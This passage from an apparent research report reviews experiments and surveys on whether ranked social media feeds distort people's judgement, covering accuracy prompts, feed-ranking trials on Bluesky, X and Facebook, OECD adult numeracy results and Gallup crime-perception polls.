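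A shift of four points is small. The results on confidence are more worrying because they concern how well people judge their own knowledge. In a further experiment with 1,000 people, confidence in final estimates was 41.6 out of 100 after an irrelevant story and 37.6 after an irrelevant verdict alone. Confidence was also higher among people whose estimates were further from 50%, especially after stories. This is direct evidence of worse calibration, but only for estimates made within minutes of reading.

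### Emotion, sharing and belief in headlines

Headline experiments come closer to what people see in a feed, but they test whether people can tell true claims from false ones, not whether they can judge probabilities. In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) asked 409 people how strongly they were feeling each of 20 emotions. The participants then rated the accuracy of 20 headlines, half of them false, presented as Facebook posts.

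People with stronger emotions of nearly every kind, including enthusiasm, fear and hostility, found the false headlines more believable. The estimated rating of false headlines rose from 1.5 out of 4 for people with the lowest levels of negative emotion to about 2.5 for those with the highest. Belief in true headlines was unrelated to almost every emotion, which suggests that the pattern was not caused by some people ticking higher numbers on every scale.

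Mood could still reflect something else about these people, so Martel and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,884 participants, encouraging some to rely on emotion and others on reason. Relying on emotion increased belief in false headlines but not in true ones. According to a review, *Determinants of individuals’ belief in fake news*, this happened whether or not the headline suited the reader's politics.

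The option to share may also distract people from accuracy. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The social media context interferes with truth discernment*, showed 3,157 Americans headlines about Covid-19 and politics. People were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they also had to say whether they would share them. Epstein adds in Husain's article, *On Social Media, Sharing Mindset Makes People Worse at Judging Accuracy*, that it is hard to think carefully about news that appears among cat memes and baby photos. The experiment did not test this further explanation, though it is plausible, because it varied the questions people answered and not the posts around the news.

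A share button is also a weaker prompt than a question that requires an answer. But feed users see the button under every post, while the participants answered questions about only a few headlines.

Visible like counts could also influence belief if readers take popularity as a sign of truth. These counts lack a denominator too, since 1,000 likes could come from 5,000 viewers or from a million. Martel and colleagues presented headlines with a picture, a byline and a source but no like count, so their results do not show whether like counts make a claim more believable. To test this, researchers would have to show the same post with different counts.

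### Reminders about accuracy

*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* combines experiments in which some participants were prompted to think about accuracy before saying which headlines they would share. On a scale from 0 to 1, people without a prompt were only 0.053 more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The prompt increased this difference by 0.038, to about 0.091. A brief reminder could not restore a lost ability to tell true from false, so the increase suggests that emotion and sharing had not destroyed it.

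This is a relative increase of 72%, which looks large because the initial difference was small. Willingness to share false headlines fell by only 0.034, or about 10%, which implies a drop from roughly 0.34 to 0.31.

The improvement suggests that some people share false headlines because they are not thinking about accuracy. Reyna (2023) likewise argues in *Social media*, a commentary on Epstein and colleagues' experiment, that focusing on accuracy helps people recognise what they already know. In the retelling experiments, a reminder on the recording screen similarly led people to pass on how reliable a forecast was.

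Focusing on accuracy may also protect people against the effect of repetition. People tend to find a headline more believable if they have seen it before, which is a concern in a feed that keeps showing popular claims. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure on perceived accuracy of news headlines* reports that this effect is weaker if people consider a headline's accuracy when they first see it.

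Many of these experiments use equal numbers of true and false headlines, but Budak and colleagues' review suggests that most people's feeds contain little false news. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* tested a reminder when 12.5%, 20% or 50% of posts were false. The reminder improved people's choices about what to share, with no clear sign that the benefit depended on the proportion of false posts.

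Inattention is only part of the explanation. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-certification* that people also share posts they acknowledge to be false, and those people cannot learn anything new from a reminder about accuracy. Accuracy prompts affect what people are willing to share, which is an indirect measure of how well they judge claims. None of these experiments tested whether a prompt would make someone offer less than $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock.

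### Testing months of use

These experiments show that emotional content and the setting in which people read it can affect judgement for minutes, or for a day in the memory study. None shows that using a feed for months weakens probabilistic reasoning. People might learn bad habits from a feed, but they might also get used to alarming posts and discount them.

To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to an engagement-based or a chronological feed for a year, and measure their judgement before, during and after. A third group could have an engagement-based feed that ranked emotional posts lower, to separate the effect of emotion from other effects of ranking.

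The tests would need to measure factual knowledge and reasoning separately. One set of questions could ask how common various crimes, diseases and accidents are. A second set would supply all the relevant figures and ask people to use them, preferably on invented subjects that no feed could have covered. For example, participants could say how much they would pay to remove a risk of one in a million and one of one in 100,000, with plain and vivid descriptions of each. They could also state their confidence in each answer, so researchers could measure calibration.

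The experiment would have to be large. Each of the two groups would need about 1,570 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 6,270 for a difference of 0.05. If scores before and after the year have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first test reduces these numbers to about 800 and 3,200. The researchers would have to recruit more people than this because some would drop out or return to their old feed.

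A random half of each group could see an accuracy prompt before the final test. If people with the engagement-based feed did worse only without the prompt, inattention would be the likely cause. If they did worse even with the prompt, and still did months after everyone had returned to the same feed, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting loss of ability.

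## Field experiments that change people's feeds

Several teams have changed real people's feeds for between ten days and six months, but nobody has yet run a year-long trial of how feeds affect judgement. One of the teams asked participants how common certain kinds of post were, then checked the answers against the true figures.

### Estimating what people post on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network that resembles X but lets outsiders build and run feeds. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) recruited 2,000 of its American users, all Democrats or Republicans, for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 presidential election.

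One group had a chronological feed. Another had an engagement-based feed, which picked posts that resembled what the user had engaged with before or that were popular across the network. The third had a "diversified extremity" feed, which also used predicted engagement but ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from accounts posting more than five times a day, and higher if they were constructive. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

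The researchers also collected about 20 million public posts, which gave them the base rates that users normally can't see. Nearly a quarter of posts were political and 6% were toxic, according to *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) in Kellogg Insight, which is published by the business school where Brady works. The chronological feeds stayed close to these rates, but the engagement-based feeds did not. After the election, users with engagement-based feeds saw 57.3% more political posts than the chronological group. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* puts the largest increases, in political posts and moral outrage, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Since the post-election increase in political posts was 57.3%, the 80% is presumably for outrage. If a quarter of the available posts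 were political, a rise of 57.3% implies an *a* of about 1.9 in the biased-sample model.

Someone who assumed this feed was representative of Bluesky would think the platform more political and toxic than it is. Each week, participants estimated what percentage of posts on Bluesky were of each kind. According to the study's published peer reviews, an early draft of the question asked about "your Bluesky social network", but a referee objected that people might describe their own feed. The final version asked about Bluesky as a whole. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the truth in the weeks before the election, after adjusting for how often people logged in.

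| What participants estimated | Chronological feed | Engagement-based feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political | 37 points too high | 33 points too high |
| Share of posts that are toxic and political | 33 points too high | 29 points too high |
| Share of posts that are emotional | 12 points too low | 13 points too low |
| How acceptable others find toxic political posts (−50 to 50) | 2 points too high | 3 points too low |

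Both groups greatly overestimated how much of Bluesky was political or toxic. But the engagement-based feed, which contained more of these posts, made the overestimates slightly smaller. After the election, the two groups' estimates no longer clearly differed. Throughout the study, the difference in estimates for emotional posts could have been due to chance.

Before the election, the engagement-based group scored 2.25 points below the chronological group on a measure that combines the estimates for all kinds of post. A positive score on this measure means an overestimate, and the average participant scored well above zero, so the lower score was closer to the truth. Brady and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as a loss of accuracy.

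This experiment is the closest to a direct test of whether a ranked feed distorts people's sense of how common something is, and the effect was small and in the unexpected direction. Perhaps people discount posts they can see are popular. They may also have formed their overestimates over years of using other services, and eight weeks would hardly change them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

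The estimates of what other people find acceptable did move away from the truth, though not as the researchers had predicted. Users of the engagement-based feed saw more toxic posts and concluded that others approved of them less. Brady suggests to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. (Northwestern University quotes him describing the error the other way round, but the supplement's figures support Kellogg Insight's version.)

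Even this error depends on the benchmark, which was the average of what all participants said they themselves found acceptable. A referee had warned that a feed might change the norm as well as people's perception of it, and that seems to have happened. The engagement-based feed lowered people's own approval of toxic posts by 4.2 points before the election, and their estimate of others' approval by 5.2 points. The estimates shifted by only about one point when measured against the views of people with the same feed.

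The engagement-based feed also led people to think that their network was more hostile to the other political side, particularly after the election. Kellogg Insight calls this an overestimate, but the supplement does not compare people's answers with how much the two sides really disliked each other. It records only whether people perceived more or less dislike, so it's unclear whether the feed made their beliefs less accurate.

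The diversified feed showed people fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight attributes the fall in toxic posts to giving the loudest accounts less prominence, but the ranking formula also penalised toxicity directly, which caused part of the fall. People's estimates of what was on Bluesky were not clearly more or less accurate with the diversified feed than with the engagement-based one.

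As an unintended side effect, the diversified feed contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based one, even though its formula promoted them. About 10% of constructive posts also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement-based feed amplified, and some of the prolific accounts that the new formula pushed down wrote a lot of reasoned commentary.

Of the 1,834 people who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who missed more than a quarter of it but relaxed this rule, with the editor's approval, to keep enough participants. Their conclusions held under other cut-offs. Participants' views on six issues, including abortion and gun control, did not become more extreme. What people liked, shared or posted did not clearly change either, but the margins of error are wide. For most kinds of post, the researchers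 could rule out a rise in engagement of 100–175%, but not one of 50%.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run two experiments at once without X's help. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some users of each feed had to switch to the other, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the ranking on and of turning it off.

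The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Each column compares people who switched with similar people who kept their old feed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
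| Pro-Russian views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking on had a clear effect on every outcome except the last, but switching it off had no clear effect on any of them. Of those who switched the ranking on, 25% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the change.

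These are opinions, not estimates of fact. Someone can come to see crime, one of the conservative priorities, as a more important issue without thinking it has become more common. The ranked feed did contain a smaller share of posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11% compared with 27%) and a larger share from political activists (27% compared with 22%). This difference matters for judgement if news reports are more likely than activists' posts to give a rate or a caveat, but the researchers did not test this.

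Adding the ranking changed opinions, but removing it did not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues explain this by the accounts people start following while the ranking is on, which they still follow after it is off. Suppose a user follows 100 equally active accounts, five of which belong to activists, so activists write 5% of her chronological feed. When she switches the ranking on, it also shows her posts from accounts she doesn't follow, and activists now write 20% of what she sees. She follows ten more activists. When she switches back, activists make up 15 of her 110 accounts and write about 14% of her chronological feed.

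An experiment that switches the ranking on compares 5% with 20%, a difference of 15 points. One that switches it off compares 20% with 14%, a difference of 6 points. The ranking is the same, but the second experiment starts after it has already changed whom people follow, and that change remains in both groups.

The data fit this account. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts. The researchers also looked at what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the ranking on than for people who had never left the chronological feed. This comparison relies on a small group, because only 599 participants supplied this information and about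 a quarter of the full sample had started on the chronological feed.

Chance probably doesn't explain the asymmetry. If switching the ranking off had fully reversed the effect on opinions, the combined score would have fallen by 0.12. The true change was probably between −0.03 and +0.06, by a rough calculation from the published results. A more serious worry is that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from everyone else. Those in the study were slightly older and more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such differences didn't alter the results, but it can't account for unmeasured differences in personality.

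### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before this study, the best-known experiments on ranking had found no political effects. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In the experiment closest to the one on X, Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 people on each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil language. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not measurably change.

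Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts, showed users fewer posts from sources on their own side, or removed political adverts. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, describe the results for political attitudes across the whole set as "robust null effects".

Two of these experiments also measured factual beliefs. When Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded Facebook sources by about a third, people believed political falsehoods as much as before. In the other, removing reshared posts made people less informed about the news, at least among participants. Facebook's staff knew that reshares often carried misinformation, but reshares also carried real political news to people who might not have seen it otherwise.

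In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed experiment in *Science*. Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and they argued that these emergency measures had reduced misinformation in the ranked feed used for comparison. Readers could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

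The criticism is strongest about what people saw, and it doesn't show that the chronological feed changed anyone's attitudes. But if the emergency measures made the ranked feed unusually clean, the two groups' feeds differed less than they would have in an ordinary month, and the experiment was a weaker test of Facebook's normal ranking than it seemed. The Bluesky team avoided this problem by building the ranking themselves.

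Gauthier and colleagues' findings also make the null result less surprising. Most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed, so a chronological feed would still show them the friends, pages and groups they had found through the ranked one.

### Moving hostile posts out of sight

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out. A more precise approach is to leave the ranking in place and move only certain posts. Piccardi and colleagues did this with hostile political posts in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans took part on X in the summer of 2024, after Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden withdrew from the race. TechRepublic's *New Algorithmic Tool Shows Social Media Polarization Isn’t Inevitable* describes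 how a browser extension used a language model to find posts that called for political violence, attacked democratic norms or showed extreme hostility to the other party.

After ten days, people whose feeds had fewer of these posts near the top felt about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. The change is small, but Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

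Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects would last longer and occur on other platforms. They invited researchers to propose new rankings, selected three of the proposals and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X for randomly chosen users, while a control group kept the platforms' usual feeds. The study included 9,386 people.

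One of the new rankings raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning. Another did the same but also lowered posts that contained insults or outrage. Two replaced political posts, one with posts that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts that both sides would probably find valuable. The last added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics, on subjects that matched the user's interests.

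Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Of the five rankings, only the one that reduced insults and outrage and the one that added news had a clear effect individually.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Simply adding these changes gives a net loss of about 15 seconds a day. Platforms may find this encouraging, although participants also reported slightly more bad experiences.

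The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side, support for political violence or perceptions of how much other people support it. The last result is particularly relevant here because it concerns how people estimate a danger. Six months of calmer feeds did not measurably change those perceptions, whereas the Bluesky users' beliefs about hostility changed within eight weeks. The two studies differed in their questions and in how they changed the feed, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

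Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the experiment's extension answered the final survey, though dropout was similar across the groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used the phone apps still saw the ordinary feeds there. Makin reports in *Scientific American* that Piccardi's team faces the same problem, since apps are technically harder to modify.

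### Leaving a platform, or following the news on it

In 2018, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues went further and removed the feed altogether, paying Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the midterm elections. Political polarisation fell by about 0.16 standard deviations, much more than in the re-ranking experiments, but people's knowledge of the news also fell, by about 0.19 standard deviations.

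In a much larger deactivation experiment before the 2020 election, leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks had no clear effect on overall political knowledge. People who left Facebook seemed to know less about the news in general and to be less likely to believe false stories circulating online. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving also seemed to reduce support for Trump, although this effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

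A feed can inform people and mislead them at the same time. Someone who leaves Facebook misses reports of real events as well as exaggerations and rumours. A knowledge test that mixes questions about both may show no change, even if the person now knows less about the news and believes fewer falsehoods.

Altay and colleagues (2025) paid people in France and Germany to follow news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. Participants learned more about current affairs and became better at telling true news from false. This is the clearest improvement in factual judgement in any of these experiments, and it came from changing whom people followed.

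The experiment also comes closer than the other trials to measuring how people weigh evidence, since telling true stories from false ones can require some judgement. But people could do better simply because they had already seen the true stories, so the experiment can't show whether they became better at evaluating unfamiliar claims.

In one part of Stray and colleagues' experiment, software added news posts to people's feeds. News knowledge did not clearly improve across the experiment as a whole. People may pay more attention to a news account they agreed to follow than to a news post they didn't ask for. The difference in results could also come from the tests, since it is easier to test people on two weeks of headlines than on six months of them.

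Ranking itself can affect how accurate people's beliefs are. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a more controlled experiment, in which simple changes to the rules for selecting content affected the beliefs people formed. The experiment took place outside any real social media service, so it shows that such an effect is possible but doesn't measure how large it is on Facebook or X.

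### The results side by side

| Trial | What changed | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues | Engagement-based instead of chronological feed on Bluesky, 8 weeks | Estimated share of political posts, before the election | 3 points lower, closer to the truth |
| Brady and colleagues | The same | Perceived hostility to the other side | Higher |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on, X, 7 weeks | Political opinions | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
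| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched off, X, 7 weeks | Political opinions | No clear effect |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed, Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | Polarisation and political knowledge | No clear effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, X, 10 days | Warmth towards the other party | 2.1 degrees higher |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on three platforms, 6 months | Affective polarisation | 0.03 standard deviations lower |
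| Stray and colleagues | The same | News knowledge | No clear effect |
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | Left Facebook, 4 weeks | Polarisation | 0.16 standard deviations lower |
| Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues | The same | News knowledge | 0.19 standard deviations lower |
| Altay and colleagues | Followed news accounts, 2 weeks | Knowledge, and telling true news from false | Better |

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from how small the effects are. An experiment needs about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, or about 8,900 if it can adjust for a similar survey taken beforehand. The Bluesky experiment was far too small for this. After a referee pointed out that its design could detect effects of about 0.10, and that effects on polarisation are usually smaller, the researchers made partisan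 dislike a secondary outcome. A null result from a study of that size is compatible with everything Stray and colleagues found.

The outcomes also differ in how easily they change. Someone who has voted for the same party for 20 years is unlikely to change sides because of seven weeks on X, but may have no firm view on a new criminal investigation. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current events but none on party loyalty. If they had measured only party loyalty, they would have found no effect from the ranking.

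Finally, the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but may bring in more political ones, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. The null results are therefore good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for a few months does little to reduce polarisation, but much weaker evidence that the feed's content has no effect. Effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation can be real without explaining much of a national trend, so the findings are consistent with Budak and colleagues' argument that social media is not a primary cause of polarisation.

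None of these experiments tested whether people became worse at using a probability or base rate they were given. A few measured factual knowledge, and the Bluesky study measured people's estimates of frequency, but only for kinds of post. No one has randomly assigned feeds and then asked people how common burglary, vaccine injuries or plane crashes are.

### Effects that these experiments cannot detect

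All these trials change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's alone. Like a company's A/B tests, they can't detect changes in what people post, because the treatment and control groups both see those changes. Clementson's argument about the supply of misinformation depends on this limitation.

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation further if a platform adopted them for everyone, because posters would then have a reason to write differently and users would also meet friends whose feeds had changed. The prediction is reasonable, but their experiment could not test it.

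Participants' earlier use of ranked feeds causes a similar problem. Most had used them for years before a trial began. If the ranking had already affected whom they followed and what they believed, a few weeks without it would not show what those choices and beliefs would have been if they had never used it. Even Gauthier and colleagues' chronological group may have included people who had previously used the ranked feed.

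An effect that an experiment can't detect might be large, small or zero, or it might go in the other direction, so we can't assume that these experiments missed large effects. For example, a chronological feed rewards people for posting often, so a platform that removed ranking could end up with more repetitive or careless posts. If the undetected effects were just larger versions of the measured ones, the Bluesky results would imply that engagement ranking makes people more accurate about how many posts are toxic.

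The deactivation experiments also limit how large an undetected effect could be. People who leave Facebook stop seeing both its ranked feed and any posts that others wrote to suit the ranking. If those posts were badly distorting their picture of the world from week to week, these people should become noticeably better informed after leaving. In 2018, people who left knew less about the news. That is hard to reconcile with current exposure greatly reducing factual knowledge in general. It doesn't settle the matter, because old beliefs can persist for more than four weeks, friends who still use Facebook can pass on what they see there, and a news quiz does not measure people's sense of risk.

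Researchers could look for the missing effects directly. To study early exposure, they could randomly assign people to a feed in the week they open an account, before the ranking has influenced whom they follow. To study the supply of posts, they could randomly assign feeds to whole communities, such as universities or towns where people mostly follow each other, and measure what people post as well as what they believe. Such a trial would need many communities, because people within a community resemble each other.

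The effect would not have to be very large to be detected. If changing the feed for everyone had ten times the effect that Stray and colleagues measured, the effect would be 0.27 standard deviations. With independent participants, about 215 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Trials of whole communities would need more people, but the main obstacle is getting a platform to change its ranking for some communities but not others.

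## Surveys of public numeracy and factual perceptions

If ranked feeds had slowly weakened people's ability to read data, a trial lasting a few months could miss the loss. Surveys repeated over many years could detect it, but their results also reflect schooling, migration, elections and much else.

### Numeracy since the early 2010s

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, tests the literacy and numeracy of adults aged 16 to 65 in its Survey of Adult Skills. The first round ran between 2011 and 2017, and about 160,000 people took part in the second, in 2022 and 2023. The OECD's *How adults’ proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares the 27 countries and regions that took part in both rounds. Average numeracy clearly rose in eight of them and clearly fell in seven. *Survey of Adult Skills 2023*,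 an OECD summary by Schleicher and Scarpetta (2024), gives the size of each change.

| Average numeracy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Rose | Finland and Singapore +17, Estonia +9, Denmark and Norway +8, Canada, England and the Netherlands +7 |
| No clear change | Chile +8, Spain and Sweden +6, Germany and Ireland +5, Japan +4, Flanders and France +3, Czechia and Italy −3, Israel −4, Austria −5 |
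| Fell | United States −7, South Korea −10, New Zealand and Slovakia −15, Hungary −17, Poland −21, Lithuania −22 |

Each of the survey's middle proficiency levels covers 50 points, so the American fall is about a seventh of a level. The two rounds were 11 years apart for most countries but only six for Hungary. The OECD also advises caution about Poland, where many people's answers followed unusual patterns.

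The simple average of the 27 changes is almost exactly zero. Much the same large platforms operate in most of these countries, so if harm from ranking had dominated the trend, scores would probably have fallen in most of them. Ranking could still have lowered scores by a few points in every country while better schooling offset the loss.

Numeracy among people aged 16 to 24 rose in ten countries, including Japan and Ireland, and fell in five, even though this group grew up with ranked feeds and might be expected to have lost the most. The share of adults at the two highest levels, who can work with rates and critically evaluate statistical claims, grew in at least 13 countries. In the United States that share stayed the same, while the share at the lowest levels grew.

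Literacy results were worse, falling clearly in 11 countries and rising only in Finland and Denmark. In the United States and Czechia, average literacy was stable between a 1990s survey and the first round of this one, then fell. That timing fits the spread of ranked feeds. Schleicher and Scarpetta mention more exposure to digital and social media as one possible cause of falling skills, along with changing reading habits, but they do not test the idea. Internet use in OECD countries rose from 76% to 93% of adults over the period, so any effect of ranking is hard to separate from the effects of everything else people do online.

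### Schooling, ageing, migration and a new test

Ageing and migration explain some of the falls in numeracy. The OECD reweighted the 2023 results to match each country's earlier mix of ages, sexes and immigrant backgrounds. After this adjustment, the five largest falls remained, but those in the United States and South Korea were no longer statistically significant. Five more countries, including Germany and Spain, would have improved.

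More adults now have degrees in nearly every country, which should have raised scores. Yet numeracy among people with higher education fell in eight countries and rose in three. Among the least educated, it fell in 13 and rose in one. The declines within both groups suggest that longer schooling has hidden a loss of skill, though a change in who gets a degree could produce the same pattern.

Suppose a third of adults score 220, a third 260 and a third 300, and only the top third have degrees. Graduates average 300 and everyone else averages 240. A decade later the scores are the same, but the middle third have degrees too. Graduates now average 280 and everyone else averages 220. Both averages have fallen by 20 points, although the population is as numerate as before.

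In Austria, England, Estonia, Finland and France, numeracy fell among the least educated people aged 45 to 65 but not among those aged 25 to 44. If younger adults use feeds more, harm from feeds should have produced the opposite pattern.

The test has also changed. In the first round most people used a laptop and about a quarter used paper, whereas in the second everyone used a tablet. The newer questions put more weight on interactive charts and critical evaluation. The OECD linked the two rounds using questions common to both, and widened its margins of error to allow for the changes. The changes can't easily explain why Finland gained 17 points while Lithuania lost 22. They could explain a small shift common to all countries, but that shift would look the same as a worldwide effect of ranking.

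### How much of the test concerns probability

According to the OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills*, 28 of the survey's 80 numeracy questions are about "data and chance". This category includes charts and averages as well as probability, which the OECD does not count separately. The OECD's *Characteristics of all items used in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* lists only nine questions as both being about data and chance and asking people to evaluate or judge something. Only three of those come from the first round. One of the hardest questions is about vaccines, but it is new, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

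The literacy test has a little more on the reliability of sources. Fifteen of its 80 questions ask readers to evaluate a text, but these may test whether readers can judge its relevance to a task or its author's intent, rather than its accuracy and credibility.

The test has no questions about how sure people are of their answers, so it can't measure calibration. It also presents everyday material, such as timetables and sales figures, in a supervised session. In the laboratory, some students ignored probability when choosing between medicines with unpleasant side effects, and someone who does as well as ever on the test could still do the same when a post frightens them. The results are good evidence against a general collapse in people's ability to read charts and calculate with rates, but weak evidence of how people judge uncertain claims in a feed.

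### Whether Americans think crime is rising

People's beliefs about facts may change even if their numeracy does not. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans whether there is more crime in the country than a year ago, and their answers can be checked against crime statistics.

In 2024, 64% of respondents said there was more crime, although FBI data show that crime fell by 4.5% that year. The share dropped to 49% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). Crime fell much faster in 2025. Homicides fell by 18.1%, according to ABC News' *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026), and KSL's article of the same title reports that violent crime fell by 9.3% and property crime by 12.4%.

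In *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher (2026) reports that 46% of Americans said crime had risen in the latest poll as of November 2026, the lowest share since 2001. At least half said so every year from 2002 to 2024. Yet by 2025 the violent crime rate was the lowest since 1968, according to *Summarizing a Historic 2025 Crime Report with Charts & Tables* (Asher, 2026), so the majority was probably wrong in many of those years.

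Much of this pessimism is older than ranked feeds. In the early 2020s, the share of Americans who thought crime was rising reached levels last seen in the 1990s, when few people were online. Americans also rate crime as far more serious nationally than where they live. Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions* finds this gap in every poll since the series began in 2000, four years before Facebook started.

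| Year | Crime is very or extremely serious nationally | The same, in the local area | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2000 | | | 43 points |
| 2023 | 63% | 17% | 46 |
| 2024 | 56% | 14% | 42 |
| 2025 | 49% | 12% | 37 |

In 2023, concern about national crime reached the highest level Gallup had recorded, but the gap between national and local concern was only three points wider than average. By 2025 the gap was six points narrower. People know their own area partly from experience and the rest of the country mostly from the media. Newspapers and television can produce such a gap as easily as a feed can, because they too report crimes from a country of over 300 million people without relating them to the size of the population.

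Fear of crime has not risen steadily either. The Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation, treats this fear as distinct from beliefs about whether crime is rising. Since 1965, Gallup has asked people whether there is anywhere within a mile of home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night. The share who said yes reached its recorded low of 29% in 2020, when ranked feeds were already widespread. It rose to 40% in 2023 and fell to 31% in 2025.

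Beliefs about local crime have moved just as quickly. In 2022, 56% of Americans said crime had risen in their area, the highest share since the question began in 1972, according to Political Wire (2022). By 2025 the share had fallen to 30%. Part of the earlier rise may have reflected experience, since Gallup also found that the share of households reporting a crime against them had jumped to 28%. A change in people's abilities is unlikely to explain such a quick reversal.

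Beliefs about different places can also move in opposite directions at once. Saad (2026) reports in *Washington, D.C., New York Reach New Highs in Perceived Safety* that more Americans rated New York and Washington as safe in November 2026 than at any point since 1990, while ratings for Minneapolis and Seattle fell to record lows.

### Partisan answers

Most of the recent improvement in beliefs about national crime came from Republicans. In 2024, with a Democrat as president, 90% of them said crime was rising. After Donald Trump returned to office, the share fell to just over half in 2025 and 35% in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose from 29% in 2024 to 45% in 2026. Republicans thus replaced Democrats as the group whose answers were closer to the crime figures, but there is no reason to think either group's ability to read data changed much in two years.

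The Marshall Project (2025), an American news organisation that covers criminal justice, describes the same pattern under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The pattern therefore goes back at least to the change of president in 2009, when ranked feeds were still fairly new. Feeds may have strengthened it by showing the two sides different crimes, but we can't tell from Gallup's figures whether they did.

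Some people may also use the question to express their opinion of the president. Pollsters could test this by paying a random half of respondents for correct answers. If the gap between the parties were smaller in the paid group, part of the gap in the unpaid group would not reflect a difference in belief.

Economic opinion is harder to check against facts. *Record Lows Say Congressional Incumbents Deserve Reelection* (Brenan, 2026) reports that Americans' ratings of the economy were negative in October 2026. But someone can call the economy poor because of high rents without being wrong about anything. A question about whether unemployment had risen over the past year would be more comparable to Gallup's question on crime.

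### People who use digital media more

National averages do not show whether heavy users of feeds differ from everyone else. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. It links digital media to greater political participation and consumption of information, but also to lower trust, more populism and more polarisation. The articles date from 2001 to 2021, according to the Hertie School in Berlin, where Oswald was a doctoral student, so many of the earlier ones must be about an internet without ranked feeds.

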